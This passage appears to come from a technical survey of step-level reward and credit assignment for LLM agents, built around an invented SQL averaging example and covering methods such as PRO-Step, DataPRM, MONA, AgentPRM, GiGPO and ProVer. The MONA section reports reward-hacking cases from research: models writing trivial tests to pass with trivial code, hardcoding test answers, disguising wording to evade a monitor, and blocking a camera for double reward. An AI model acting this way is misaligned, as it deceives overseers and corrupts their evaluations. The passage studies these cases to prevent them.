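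A step can be good because it makes the agent more likely to succeed. *Evaluating Step-by-step Reasoning Traces* (2025) calls this utility, as distinct from validity, and finds that researchers often train a scorer on one and test it on the other. In the results it reviews, scorers trained on utility were significantly worse at finding invalid steps than scorers trained on validity from the same base model. A valid step can also be useless. *PRMBench* (2025) therefore has scorers rate validity and redundancy separately, so a true sentence that repeats an earlier one can pass on validity and fail on redundancy.

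When an agent looks things up, its claims also need support from what it has seen. In *PRO-Step*, Kim, Lee and Kim (2026) sampled up to 128 attempts at each question from three question-answering datasets and had different scorers pick the best attempt. As the number of attempts grew, the *VersaPRM* scorer and one trained on mathematics picked worse answers, often worse than a majority vote. Kim and colleagues explain that these scorers check whether the reasoning is coherent but not whether the documents support it. A larger pool then gives them more plausible but unsupported answers to choose from.

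Sound method is a broader standard. *FaithMed* (2026), which trains models for medical reasoning, uses the stages of evidence-based medicine: asking a clear question, acquiring evidence, appraising it, applying it and assessing the result. It scores each step only on the criteria that fit it. The opening step is scored on asking, and a search is scored on acquiring. Once the model has retrieved something, its steps are also scored on appraising and applying it, and the final answer is scored on assessing. The method then compares steps taken in similar situations, so it rewards a search for being better than the alternatives available to an agent with the same information.

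A separate criterion should cover whether a step follows instructions and avoids harm. An agent could compute the March average by copying every customer's order history into a public spreadsheet. The average would be correct and the evidence for it complete, but a company would not want training to encourage that step.

Approval in advance differs from the other criteria mainly in timing. An overseer judges whether a proposed step is a good idea before it has any consequences. The overseer may well consider correctness, evidence or method, but without hindsight.

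### The March case under each criterion

The changes in the chance of success below are the same invented figures as before.

| Step | Correct in itself | Change in chance of success | Evidence supports it | Sound method | Obeys instructions, avoids harm | Approved in advance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Lists the tables | Good | +0.05 | No claim to support | Good | Good | Good |
| 2. Inspects the orders table | Good | +0.05 | Good | Good | Good | Good |
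| 3. Assumes cancelled orders are too few to matter | Bad | −0.20 | Bad | Bad | Good | Bad |
| 4. Averages all March orders | Divided | 0 | Bad | Bad | Bad | Bad |
| 5. Checks the report, then recomputes | Good | +0.65 | Good | Good | Good | Good, in two decisions |
| 6. Reports the corrected average | Good | +0.05 | Good | Good | Good | Good |

At step 1 the agent makes no factual claim, so there is nothing for evidence to support. A scorer that grades only evidence needs a rule for such steps, because scoring them as failures would discourage the agent from gathering information.

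Step 3 passes the instruction-following criterion because the agent has only formed a careless belief. The company asked for the average of completed orders, and the agent does not depart from that request until step 4, when its query includes cancelled orders.

The other five criteria all reject step 3, but two of them do so only because of how the facts turned out. If just two of 40,000 March orders had been cancelled, the assumption would have been true and would have left the chance of success roughly unchanged, so those two criteria would not have rejected the step. The other three still would have, because the agent had no evidence for the assumption, a careful analyst would have run the count, and an overseer would have asked for it.

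Step 4 gets a mixed result on correctness because the query follows logically from step 3 but returns the wrong figure. Its score for the chance of success is zero because this agent almost always runs this query after step 3, and the drop to 0.3 already takes that into account. A score of zero means that the step is no worse than what the agent usually does from that point, so it can still be a mistake. An overseer who has seen the status column at step 2 would reject the query, but one who sees only steps 3 and 4 might approve it.

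All six criteria favor step 5, but by very different amounts. The +0.65 is large because the agent had made a mistake and the report happened to expose it. If the agent had counted the cancelled orders at step 3, the same check would have been just as careful but would have added almost nothing to its chance of success. An overseer judging in advance wouldn't know that the report would reveal a mistake, but would probably approve of reading it as a sensible precaution. The overseer would have to decide separately whether to approve the recomputation, because the reason for it appears only after the agent has read the report.

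### Two written standards

Qiu and colleagues wrote their standard for data analysis, where they found that general-purpose scorers missed silent errors and penalized useful exploration. In one example, an agent assumed that a file had an entry called "dataset", and the interpreter returned an error. The agent learned something about the file from the error, but existing scorers gave such steps low scores even in attempts that went on to succeed.

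Their scorer, DataPRM, therefore has three labels. A sound step that advances the solution scores 1. A step with an error scores 0.5 if the environment's response gives the agent a chance to correct it. A step scores 0 if it contains a basic flaw or an invention that leads to a dead end. Qiu and colleagues derive these labels from a formula:

$$R(a_t) = \tfrac{1}{2}\,G(a_t) + \tfrac{1}{2}\,I(a_t)$$

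Here $G$ is 1 if the step makes progress toward the goal, and $I$ is 1 if the step gives the agent information about the environment. In theory, $I$ should measure how much the step changes the agent's beliefs. Annotators can't measure that reliably, so Qiu and colleagues use a yes-or-no label instead.

The formula also allows a step that makes progress but teaches the agent nothing, a combination the labels leave out. When the March agent reports its answer at step 6, it takes such a step, which would earn 0.5, the same as a useful error. Qiu and colleagues avoid this by assuming that a correct step also confirms the agent's reasoning. Step 3 brings neither progress nor information, so the formula gives it 0. But the written definition reserves 0 for errors from which the agent cannot recover, and this agent did recover.

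DataPRM can run its own code on the data before it scores a step. At step 4, it could count the cancelled orders and find the problem the agent had missed. Another language model, DeepSeek-V3.2, wrote the final training labels, which agreed with human judgment in 86% of 100 spot checks. When DataPRM chose among 16 attempts at each task in DABStep, a data-analysis benchmark, the chosen answers were right 40.9% of the time, compared with 38.0% for majority voting. Without the 0.5 label, the figure was 39.8%, so the middle label contributed about one point of the 2.9-point gain and other parts of the design contributed the rest.

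Kim and colleagues wrote their rubric for agents that answer questions by searching, often in several stages. It combines logic and evidence into a single label, good or bad, with a written explanation. A step is labeled bad by default and can be good only if it makes a verifiable contribution. Any claim that the retrieved documents don't support counts as an invention, even if it is true. The rubric also covers mistaken identities, vague or repeated searches, answers given without a successful search, and recovery after a failure.

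Kim and colleagues trained their scorer on 109,664 steps that a language model, QwQ-32B, had labeled under this rubric. They then had a stronger model, Claude Opus 4.7, relabel 500 steps under the same rubric, and the two models agreed on 81% of them. Cohen's kappa, which measures agreement beyond chance (0 is none, 1 is perfect), was 0.82 on final answers, 0.52 on searches and only 0.12 on steps of pure reasoning. Only 50 of the 500 steps were pure reasoning, and Kim and colleagues attribute the disagreement on them to the subjectivity of deciding whether a thought adds anything useful. Step 3 of the March case is also pure reasoning, so models applying this rubric may disagree most about steps like it.

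### Steps that are hard to score

Suppose the monthly report had been wrong, and reading it at step 5 had led the agent to replace a correct average with an incorrect one. Checking the report would still have been sound method, and an overseer would still have approved it. Whether the check raised the chance of success depends on when someone measures that chance. The check raises it on average over everything the report might have contained, because company reports are usually right, but the chance is lower once the agent has read this particular report.

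The PRO-Step rubric is harsh on this kind of bad luck. It favors specific queries and counts against queries that return irrelevant material, but it has no rule for a specific query that returns nothing relevant. Kim and colleagues trained a scorer on labels that a model assigned using this rubric. The labeling model had the search results and the correct answer, while the scorer is given only the query. The scorer should therefore penalize unlucky queries less than the labels do, since it has no way to identify which good queries will fail.

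Conversely, an unsound step can happen to succeed. A scorer based on outcomes doesn't penalize it, and *The Lessons of Developing Process Reward Models in Mathematical Reasoning* (2025) found that even scorers meant to check the process failed to penalize bad reasoning when the answer was right. The problem got worse when developers tuned a scorer only for picking correct answers. Under the PRO-Step rubric, an unsupported assumption is bad even if it is true.

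Kim and colleagues used 1,500 questions to measure how often agents reach correct answers through flawed steps. They trained one policy to prefer steps that led to better answers, and another, PRO-Step, on the same search data with the step scorer's verdict added. A flawed step preceded the final answer in 40.3% of the first policy's correct attempts and 26.8% of PRO-Step's. PRO-Step also answered more questions correctly, 474 compared with 447. However, QwQ-32B judged the flaws under the same rubric that had produced the training labels. The result therefore shows that the policy learned to follow the rubric, but it is weaker evidence that its reasoning improved by other standards. ReasonRAG, an earlier system that scores steps by their final answers, had a rate of 21.6%. Its difference from PRO-Step was not statistically significant, and it answered fewer questions correctly, 430.

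The verdict also served mainly to break ties, with a weight of 0.3 alongside a score for the final answer. At that weight, average accuracy on five benchmarks rose from 32.7% to 34.5%. It was 31.4% at a weight of 0.5 and 33.4% at 1.0. The pattern is irregular, so it is hard to say how much of the gain would carry over to another setting.

The two written standards differ most on exploration that finds nothing. Suppose the March agent looks for a separate table of refunds and learns that there isn't one. Qiu and colleagues' formula gives the search half credit, because the agent now knows more about the database. Kim and colleagues' rubric would probably mark it as bad for returning nothing relevant, and would reward only a new strategy afterward. The agent's chance of success would hardly change, or would fall slightly if it had few turns left. Half credit seems right for the first search,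 but not for an identical second one, which teaches the agent nothing and which both standards would mark down.

When an agent corrects its own error, the scorer has to reward the repair without giving agents a reason to make errors first. Scoring each step by the change in the chance of success does this automatically. In the March case, the mistake and the repair together earn −0.20 + 0.65 = +0.45, the same as going straight from 0.5 to 0.95 by counting the cancelled orders. Adding up the three labels would favor the error, because a correctable error followed by a good repair earns 1.5, while doing the work properly in one step earns only 1. Qiu and colleagues instead average the labels over the attempt, which gives 0.75 for the error and repair and 1 for getting it right.

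A scorer that stops at the first error can't reward a later step that fixes it. Kim and colleagues note that earlier methods discarded every step after an error. Their own method keeps these steps because a search agent can recover with a better query.

Some steps after an error are competent work on the wrong problem. In one of Kim and colleagues' examples, an agent confused Vernon Sewell with John Sewell. A further search for John Sewell's biography might have been specific, successful and fully supported by documents, but useless. Their rubric marks a step as bad if its reasoning has the wrong person. Step 4 of the March case is similar. A scorer that uses the chance of success puts the whole penalty on step 3, where the attempt went wrong. One that judges correctness might penalize step 4 as well, which counts the same mistake twice. The second penalty could still help, because the agent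 had seen the status column and could have added a filter to its query at step 4. If only step 3 is penalized, the agent has little reason to learn to correct the mistake one step later.

### Approval in advance as a training method

At Google DeepMind, Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025), in *MONA*, built a training method on approval in advance. Ordinary reinforcement learning adjusts an action according to its own reward plus all the rewards that follow. MONA, short for Myopic Optimization with Non-myopic Approval, drops the later rewards and adds a judgment by the overseer:

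$$\text{ordinary: } \; r_t + \mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_{k>t} r_k\Big] \qquad\qquad \text{MONA: } \; r^I_t + r^A_t$$

Here $r^I_t$ is the immediate reward, and $r^A_t$ is the approval, which is the overseer's estimate of how much the action improves the prospects for the rest of the task. The optimization is myopic because nothing that happens after a step affects the update to that step. The agent can still learn to plan ahead, but only in ways the overseer expects to work.

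MONA is meant to prevent multi-step reward hacking, in which two or more steps together earn an undeserved reward that none of them would have earned alone. Suppose the March agent reformats the monthly report in a way that happens to make the automatic checker accept any total. The step looks like harmless tidying to an overseer. Under ordinary training, the final reward reinforces the reformatting, even though nobody has understood what it does. Under MONA, the reformatting earns only what the overseer thinks tidying is worth. The later reward doesn't reinforce it, so the overseer doesn't have to detect the trick.

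Farquhar and colleagues tested this by giving ordinary training and MONA exactly the same rewards. In one task, a language model first wrote test cases for a programming problem and then wrote code to pass them. The reward for the tests depended on whether they were valid and correct, but not on whether they covered the whole problem. With ordinary training, the model learned to write correct but very easy tests, such as a set that all had the same answer, and then trivial code that passed them. With MONA, it earned less measured reward but did better on separate, high-quality tests. The pattern held across ten runs of each method. In another task, ordinary training taught the model to get forbidden information past a monitor by disguising the wording, but MONA did not.

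Attempts could run longer in a small grid world, where the agent was supposed to push one block into a hole, after which a camera would end the game. An agent that looked enough steps ahead learned to block the camera with one block and push both into the hole for a double reward. A fully myopic agent with good approval did the task as intended. When Farquhar and colleagues added errors to the approval, the agent had to look somewhat further ahead to succeed, but even with large errors there was a range of look-ahead lengths at which it did the task without cheating.

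The protection disappears if approval depends on what actually happens. In one variant, Farquhar and colleagues let a frozen copy of the model finish the task after each step and used its result as the approval. Training was still myopic, but the hacking returned because the model learned to influence the frozen copy. They therefore rule out step scores calculated backward from results. In their ranking, the safest approval comes from an overseer who asks whether the step would help if the overseer had to finish the task. The experiments used a somewhat looser version, in which the overseer predicts how useful a step will be without seeing what the agent does next. Forecasts from a more capable predictor, such as a prediction market, rank lower, followed by simulations. Playing out the real task and scoring the result ranks last, and amounts to ordinary reinforcement learning.

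MONA doesn't address hacks within a single step. In the programming task, the model sometimes wrote code that simply listed the expected answer to each test. Farquhar, Lindner and Shah argue that these hacks are easier to detect and usually less dangerous than multi-step hacks, so designers should keep steps small enough to evaluate.

MONA also sacrifices some capability. In 2016, the Go program AlphaGo played move 37 in its second game against Lee Sedol, which experts first took for a blunder and later recognized as brilliant. An overseer would have had no reason to approve it. MONA would make such discoveries difficult or impossible, but Farquhar and colleagues accept this loss because the method also excludes harmful strategies that people can't understand. They didn't recommend it for the systems of early 2025, whose reward hacking they expected developers to notice and fix.

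### Byrnes's objections, and replies

Byrnes has since added MONA to the title of the 2023 critique of process-based supervision, as another name for the same idea. Byrnes accepts that this kind of training makes agents safer, and objects mainly that it makes them less capable. An agent trained this way optimizes only how its next step would look to an auditor, not whether the project succeeds, and Byrnes doubts that such an agent could accomplish anything significant.

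Part of the difficulty is that the auditor hasn't been doing the work. Byrnes imagines an AI that is designing an airplane and proposes emailing a bolt supplier to ask what temperature its factory treats steel at. This may be an excellent idea, but the auditor would need to know the whole design to see why. Since only the auditor cares about progress, it would have to pick this email out of a thousand or a million similar proposals that lead nowhere, not just accept it when it comes.

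In the discussion of the MONA post, a reader raised a related worry that agents would learn to please their judges without getting anything done. Shah replied that the overseer sees the history of the attempt. If the overseer approves a click on the wrong link while the agent is booking a restaurant, it can next approve the step that returns to the right page. Shah expected such an agent to be somewhat inefficient but still useful. This argument is convincing for restaurant bookings and for the March case, where anyone who has read step 2 can judge step 4, but less so for the airplane, where the history may be too long and technical for the overseer to follow. Another participant suggested that AI models could debate each step in front of a human judge, which might help if the debaters reliably pointed out what mattered.

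Byrnes expects steps that gather information to suffer most, because much of the work of figuring something out is hard to explain. Shah's reply also partly addresses this problem. For agents that use computers, Shah would let the overseer see the immediate result of an action, but nothing later. If the March agent counted the cancelled orders, the overseer would see the count before judging the query. Approval would then depend slightly on outcomes, which Shah considered safe.

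Byrnes and Farquhar and colleagues agree that moves like move 37 would be lost. Byrnes sees this as a serious loss of capability, while Farquhar and colleagues accept it as part of the trade-off. The size of the loss depends on how good the outcome reward was. In the programming task, that reward was flawed, and the MONA agent was the better programmer. Byrnes had written that the loss might be zero or even negative for the systems of the time. But both language-model tasks had only two steps, so they don't show what would happen on a long project where the overseer gradually loses track.

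Byrnes also doubts that approving steps would control what the agent wants. To predict an auditor's verdict, a capable agent has to form expectations about the future, since the auditor's own expectations influence the verdict. The agent could come to care about that future for its own sake and act on this in a situation training didn't cover. Researchers call this goal misgeneralization, where an agent learns a goal that fits the rewards it received in training but produces unintended behavior under new conditions. Karnofsky replied that the method was never meant to rule out dangerous planning. The hope was that unintended behavior might not arise if training didn't specifically reinforce it. Farquhar, Lindner and Shah also offer no guarantee, and accept that an agent might choose a single step that commits its later selves to a goal of its own.

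## Estimating a step's worth from later success

A trainer can estimate the chance of later success without asking anyone to judge the step, by letting the agent continue from a given point many times and counting how often it succeeds. The obstacle is the number of attempts required, which researchers have found several ways to reduce.

### State value, action value and advantage

Let $R(\tau)$ be the outcome reward of a trajectory, 1 for success and 0 for failure. The state value $V^\pi(s)$ is then the chance of success if policy $\pi$ takes over at $s$, and the action value $Q^\pi(s,a)$ is the chance if the agent takes action $a$ first. The advantage $A^\pi(s,a)$ is $Q^\pi(s,a) - V^\pi(s)$, as before. The state value is also the average of the action values, weighted by how often the policy chooses each action:

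$$V^\pi(s) = \sum_a \pi(a \mid s)\, Q^\pi(s,a)$$

In this example, the March agent checks its totals less often than in the earlier ones, so a mistake at step 3 does more damage. The figures are again invented.

| Point in the attempt | Chance of success | Advantage of the step just taken |
|---|---|---|
| Start | 0.50 | |
| After step 1, listing the tables | 0.50 | 0 |
| After step 2, inspecting the orders table | 0.60 | +0.10 |
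| After step 3, assuming cancelled orders don't matter | 0.20 | −0.40 |
| After step 4, averaging all orders | 0.20 | 0 |
| After step 5, checking the report and recomputing | 0.90 | +0.70 |
| After step 6, reporting the corrected average | 1.00 | +0.10 |

Step 1 has an advantage of zero because this agent nearly always begins by listing the tables. At step 3, suppose the agent makes the careless assumption one time in three, with a 0.2 chance of success afterward, and otherwise counts the cancelled orders, with a 0.8 chance. The weighted average is 0.6, which is the value after step 2. Making the assumption therefore has an advantage of −0.4, and counting the cancelled orders has an advantage of +0.2. Advantages always average to zero when weighted by how often the agent makes each choice.

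Each advantage in the table is the next state's value minus the current state's value. This is exact if the environment gives no reward before the end and always responds to a given action in the same way. If the response varies, the difference also includes luck, so part of the +0.70 at step 5 may come from what the report happened to show. To remove the luck, a trainer would go back to the point before step 5, repeat the action several times, and average over the responses.

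### How many rollouts it takes

Nobody knows the true values, so the trainer estimates them from $K$ rollouts that start at $s$:

$$\hat V(s) = \frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K} R_k, \qquad \text{standard error} = \sqrt{\frac{V(s)\,(1-V(s))}{K}}$$

The standard error is the typical distance between the estimate and the true value. With 20 rollouts before step 3 and 20 after it, the standard error of the difference is

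$$\sqrt{\frac{0.6 \times 0.4}{20} + \frac{0.2 \times 0.8}{20}} = \sqrt{0.012 + 0.008} \approx 0.14$$

Estimates of the −0.40 advantage would therefore usually fall between −0.68 and −0.12. Forty rollouts are enough to show that step 3 did harm, but not how much. They are too few to show whether step 2 helped, because its true advantage of +0.10 is smaller than the estimate's standard error of 0.16. Reducing that error to 0.05 would take about 196 rollouts at each point.

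Neighboring steps can share rollouts, because the value after step 2 is also the value before step 3. The six steps then need 120 rollouts, since the result after step 6 is already known. But with sharing, if the rollouts after step 3 happen to go well, step 3 looks less harmful than it was and step 4 looks worse by the same amount.

The software repairs mentioned earlier take 64 turns and 131,000 tokens per attempt, so running 20 rollouts from each turn would require 1,280 partial attempts to score one trajectory. Rollouts that start later are shorter, so the total is equivalent to about 650 full attempts, or 85 million tokens. GRPO with a group of eight would need to repeat this for each trajectory. VinePPO, which Zhang reviews, estimates values this way for mathematical reasoning, where solutions are shorter and there is no external environment to restore.

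Zhang also works out that such a comparison measures a step's effect only if the trainer restores the same state before each branch and continues every branch with the same policy, time limit and checker. The trainer must also say what the step is compared with. The assumption at step 3 is worth 0.4 less than the agent's average choice, but 0.6 less than counting the cancelled orders. Branches with identical setups can still differ, because feeding saved text back into a model doesn't exactly recreate its internal state. Zhang therefore recommends repeating some identical branches to measure this noise.

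Logs alone can't always replace restored states. Zhang proves this with an abstract example, which can be put in terms of databases. Suppose an agent chooses between a live database and a backup by following a status message that is missing from the log, and every logged attempt succeeds. Perhaps the live database always works and the backup works half the time, or the other way round. The log would look the same in both cases, but always choosing the live database would be the better rule only in the first. More logs of the same kind would not show which case is true.

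### The same mistake under a different policy

The earlier March agent lost 0.20 at step 3 and this one loses 0.40. Both figures can be right because the two agents are different policies making the same mistake.

Suppose further training produces an agent that almost always compares its total with the report. Its chance of success might be 0.95 before step 3 and 0.93 after it. The assumption is as careless as before, but its advantage is only −0.02, and measuring that with a standard error of 0.01 would take more than 1,100 rollouts from before the step and as many from after it. In practice the step would look harmless. *AgentPRM* (Xi, Liao and colleagues, 2025) gives a web-browsing example in which an agent that clicks the wrong button can return with the back button. The wrong click uses up a turn but hardly changes the chance of success. Such mistakes become dangerous when the agent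 later works somewhere without a back button, or for a company that has no monthly report.

A good step can look worthless for the same reason. Counting the cancelled orders does not help if the policy then fails to exclude them from its query. Once the policy learns to exclude them, the count becomes valuable. Scores based on later success therefore go out of date as training proceeds, and a trainer must re-estimate them.

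### A scorer trained on rollouts

Zhang treats trained scorers, judges and probability ratios as predictions of a step's effect, unless someone has checked them against restored states or similar evidence. Such predictions can still be useful, and they take much less compute than measuring the effect directly. AgentPRM, which Choudhury published in February 2025, uses rollouts to train a process reward model (PRM) that predicts action values. The PRM can then score new steps without further rollouts. Training repeats three stages.

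In the first stage, the current policy makes 10,000 attempts at tasks in ALFWorld, the text-based household game. The target for an action is the average described earlier, taken over the attempts $G(s,a)$ that chose it in the same situation. Apart from a discount for later rewards, it is

$$\hat Q(s,a) = \frac{1}{|G(s,a)|}\sum_{\tau \in G(s,a)} R(\tau)$$

If the agent opened the same cabinet at the same point in ten attempts and six of them succeeded, the target is 0.6. If it took an action in only one attempt, the target is that attempt's result, so a careless step followed by a lucky recovery would have a target of 1.

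The second stage trains the PRM, written $Q_\phi$, to predict the targets. If the PRM predicts $q$ for a step whose target is $\hat Q$, the loss for that step is

$$\ell(q) = -\hat Q \ln q \;-\; (1-\hat Q)\ln(1-q)$$

and training minimizes the average loss over the recorded steps.

When the target is 0.6, the loss is lowest, at 0.67, if the PRM predicts 0.6. A prediction of 0.9 raises the loss to 0.98. The PRM therefore learns to predict a probability, whereas a yes-or-no label would push its predictions toward 0 or 1.

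In the third stage, the policy proposes responses and the update favors those with higher predicted values:

$$\pi_i = \arg\max_\pi \; \mathbb{E}\big[Q_\phi(s,a)\big] - \beta\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{i-1}\big)$$

The last term is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how far the new policy's probabilities have moved from those of the previous round. It is included because the PRM was trained on the previous policy's attempts and becomes less reliable as the policy moves away from them. Action values are enough for the update because it ranks two responses to the same situation, and subtracting the same state value from both would not change their order.

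Choudhury ran three rounds with a three-billion-parameter model. On 134 unfamiliar games, the success rate rose from 64.9% before the first round to 73.9% after it, then to 85.8% after the second and 88.1% after the third. The last rise amounts to three games, too few to show that the third round helped. Within a round, success leveled off when the policy began to exploit the PRM's errors. The final agent reached 91.0% when it proposed 16 responses at each turn and took the one the PRM scored highest.

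The policy also limited progress because it proposed too few good actions for the PRM to choose from. When Choudhury repeated the first round with the same PRM but took half the starting situations from a stronger agent's attempts, success peaked at 82% instead of 73.9%. Prompting the policy to try different strategies during training raised the peak to 84%.

Choudhury also trained a PRM to predict which of two actions in a situation was better, expecting this local judgment to be easier. The results were about the same, possibly because the comparison needs situations with at least two recorded actions, which left much less training data.

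### Promise and progress

Xi and colleagues gave their own scorer the same name, AgentPRM, in November 2025. Their PRM also predicts action values, which they call the promise of a step. They add a second loss for progress, the change in promise from one step to the next. With $M_t$ for the PRM's prediction after step $t$ and $\hat Q_t$ for its target, the loss is

$$\mathcal{L} = \mathbb{E}\Big[\tfrac{1}{2}\big(M_t - \hat Q_t\big)^2\Big] + \beta\,\mathbb{E}\Big[\big((M_t - M_{t-1}) - (\hat Q_t - \hat Q_{t-1})\big)^2\Big]$$

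The paper's example for the second term is an agent that has to leave a page, log in, and return before it can post a comment. Going to the login page seems to lead away from the goal, but the agent can't succeed without it. A PRM with perfect predictions would already score that step correctly, and the second term would then be zero. The term changes the kind of error that training tolerates.

Suppose the true values are 0.60 before step 3 and 0.20 after it. One PRM predicts 0.80 and 0.40, and another predicts 0.40 both times. Both are off by 0.20 on each value, but the first gets the size of the drop right and the second predicts no drop, so the first is better for scoring steps. The promise loss is the same for both PRMs, while the progress loss penalizes only the second.

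To avoid extra rollouts, Xi and colleagues build their targets from complete attempts and the PRM's own later predictions, an approach called temporal-difference learning:

$$\delta_t = r_t + \gamma M_t - M_{t-1}, \qquad \hat A_t = \sum_{k \ge 0} (\gamma\lambda)^k\, \delta_{t+k}, \qquad \hat Q_t = \hat A_t + M_{t-1}$$

Here $r_t$ is the reward at step $t$, which is zero until the last step, and $\gamma$ is the discount factor. The target for the last step is the actual result. Each earlier target adds up the later changes in the prediction, with less weight on changes further ahead. The parameter $\lambda$, set to 0.95 in the paper, controls how fast the weight declines. Errors in the PRM's predictions for late steps carry over into the targets for earlier ones.

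The main test used the PRM to guide a search. At each turn, the agent proposed eight actions for each of eight partial attempts, and the PRM chose which eight to keep. On WebShop, a simulated store with 1.18 million products, a three-billion-parameter agent guided by the PRM succeeded on 76.0% of 100 tasks. It succeeded on 57.0% with a scorer trained only on final outcomes, and on 54.5% with one that gave every step its attempt's final result. The corresponding scores on TextCraft, a crafting game, were 56.7, 43.3 and 44.3. On BabyAI, a grid world, the PRM was barely ahead of the scorer that gave every step the final result, with 89.8 against 89.1.

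Xi and colleagues also compared their temporal-difference targets with rollout labels, which used 1.9 times as many sampled tokens on WebShop and 2.8 times as many on BabyAI. The WebShop search reached 70.5% with the rollout labels and 76.0% with the temporal-difference targets. But the rollout labels were crude, because a step counted as 1 if any of 16 rollouts succeeded and as 0 otherwise. From a point with a 0.2 chance of success, at least one of 16 rollouts succeeds about 97% of the time, so step 3 of the March case would almost always have counted as good. Labelling each step with its share of successful rollouts would have made a stronger comparison.

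### Comparing attempts that pass through the same state

Group-in-Group Policy Optimization (GiGPO) needs neither a trained scorer nor extra rollouts. Feng, Xue and colleagues (2025), in *Group-in-Group Policy Optimization for LLM Agent Training*, start from the group of attempts that GRPO already collects. They look for states that occur more than once, either in different attempts or because one attempt returned to the same page or room. At each repeated state, they compare the actions that the agent took there. The return of a step is its later reward, with a discount for delay, and the step advantage is

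$$R_t = \sum_{k \ge t} \gamma^{\,k-t} r_k, \qquad A^S(a_t) = \frac{R_t - \text{mean return at that state}}{F}$$

where $F$ is either the standard deviation of those returns or simply 1. The final advantage adds a multiple of $A^S$ to the usual advantage of the whole attempt.

In one of the paper's examples, an agent in WebShop looks at a page of search results. In one attempt it opens the second item, which is wrong, goes back, opens the first item and succeeds. In another attempt it clicks "next page" from the same results and fails. If we assume a discount of 0.95 per step and a purchase right after the first item opens, the returns are 0.95 for opening the first item, 0.86 for the second and 0 for the next page. This ranking is correct, but the average return is 0.60, so opening the wrong item gets an advantage of about +0.25, not far below the +0.35 for the right one. The two are close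 because the agent needed only two more steps to correct its error, and only the discount lowers the return for the wrong item.

Feng and colleagues report gains over GRPO of more than 12% on ALFWorld and more than 9% on WebShop, with almost no added computing time. Both environments have many repeated states, which most research tasks lack. *KnowGPO* (2026) measured how often states repeat for search agents, treating two states as equal if the retrieved text was similar enough. Only 51.8% of steps fell into a group with at least one other step, and 79.4% of the groups contained a single step. A step alone in its group has no other step to be compared with, so its step advantage is zero. *KnowGPO* instead groups steps by the knowledge the agent has gathered so far, which puts many more steps into usable groups.

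Even matching states may not be comparable. Two March agents can be looking at the same list of columns when only one of them has counted the cancelled orders. Fan and Liu (2026), in *Progress- and Reliability-Oriented Group Policy Optimization for Agentic Reinforcement Learning*, also require recent observations to match. This makes the comparisons fairer, but 33.7% of WebShop steps and 44.5% of ALFWorld steps then receive no signal from them, because they have no match or all their matches had the same return.

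For those steps, Fan and Liu rely mostly on the difference in estimated value between one state and the next. They estimate these values from the same batch of attempts, combining short histories, which have more matches, with longer ones, which are more specific. They give more weight to estimates based on many attempts with similar returns. With a 1.5-billion-parameter model, their method had a success rate of 90.1% on ALFWorld, compared with 87.8% for the best rival, and 71.5% on WebShop, compared with 67.6%.

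Small groups also produce noisy estimates, even when the matches are fair. *Back to the Definition* (2026) points out that GiGPO learns about a state only from attempts that passed through it. It connects the attempts into a graph so that estimates for one state can use information from others. *AdaStep* (2026) keeps GiGPO's comparisons but gives them less weight at states where the choice of action explains little of the variation in returns.

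### Letting a judge choose where to test

If rollouts at every step take too much compute, a trainer can run them only at the few steps that seem decisive. *Targeting Pivotal Decisions for Credit Assignment in Agentic Reinforcement Learning* (Jung, Ramesh and colleagues, 2026) does this with a method called ProVer. The method starts with eight attempts at one task, some but fewer than half of them successful. A language model judge reads one successful attempt and can search the failed ones for recurring difficulties. It then picks out a segment of at most four turns that may explain the success.

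The judge's opinion ends there. The trainer restores the states just before and just after the segment, runs eight continuations from each, and computes

$$\hat\Delta = \hat V_{\text{after}} - \hat V_{\text{before}}$$

If $\hat\Delta$ is positive, the trainer adds it to the GRPO advantage of the tokens in the segment. If not, the attempt keeps its ordinary advantage.

In the March case, a judge that saw other attempts fail with the wrong average would probably pick step 5. The rollouts would put its advantage near +0.70, so the habit of checking would earn extra credit. The assumption at step 3 would keep the positive advantage that GRPO gives every step in the same successful attempt, because ProVer can add credit but never assigns blame to a particular step.

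The average scores below cover ALFWorld, WebShop and a set of search questions, for models of two and four billion parameters.

| Method | 2B model | 4B model |
|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 54.1 | 60.1 |
| GRPO with as many extra attempts as ProVer uses | 53.6 | 59.8 |
| GiGPO | 55.5 | 59.9 |
| Rollouts at fixed points (SPO-chain) | 50.5 | 60.6 |
| A judge's verdicts used directly as credit (CriticSearch) | 54.3 | 62.3 |
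| ProVer | 59.4 | 64.4 |

Extra attempts did not help GRPO, so ProVer's gain must come from how it uses them. The choice of segment matters too. When Jung and colleagues replaced the judge with a random choice, only 19.5% of the chosen segments on the search questions had a positive effect in the rollouts, compared with 58.5% to 72.4% when any of four judges chose them. Training with random segments gave about the same average as plain GRPO. The strongest judge did not produce the best agent on any of the three tasks. GiGPO's advantage over GRPO disappeared on the larger model, where a loss on WebShop offset a gain on ALFWorld.

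ProVer generated between 2.4% and 16.8% more tokens than GRPO, a small increase for a method based on rollouts. But its estimates are noisy because it uses only eight rollouts before and eight after each segment. For a change in the chance of success from 0.6 to 0.2, the standard error would be 0.22. ProVer also discards negative estimates, so the errors no longer cancel. If the true chance of success is 0.3 both before and after a segment, the estimate is still positive about 39% of the time, and the segment gets credit even though it had no effect. The reported scores average three evaluation runs, which doesn't show how much they would change if someone repeated the training.

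### The worth of a fact

Search agents rarely reach the same state twice, but different attempts often discover the same fact. *Dense Process Supervision for Search Agents via Fact Utility Estimation* (2026) builds its step scores on this. Its agent, FactAgent, reads the search results and then writes down what it learned as short structured facts. The trainer groups facts that mean the same thing, so that "A was born in B" and "A originates from B" count as one. If $N$ attempts in the group found a fact and $S$ of them succeeded, its estimated success rate and its utility are

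$$P = \frac{S + 0.5}{N + 1}, \qquad V_{\text{fact}} = P - \text{success rate of the whole group}$$

The added constants keep small numbers from producing extreme estimates. A fact found once, in a successful attempt, gets a success rate of 0.75 instead of 1. Suppose three of eight attempts succeed, and the fact that some March orders were cancelled was found in four attempts, including all three successful ones. The fact's success rate is then 3.5/5 = 0.70. Subtracting the overall success rate, 3/8 = 0.375, gives a utility of about +0.33.

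The trainer adds up the utilities of the distinct facts an agent holds and passes the sum through a function that keeps it between −1 and 1. The reward is the change in this number after a step. If the cancelled orders were the agent's first recorded fact, the reward would be about 0.31. The search that found the fact gets 20% of the reward, and the step that recorded it gets 80%. Restating a fact in other words adds no reward.

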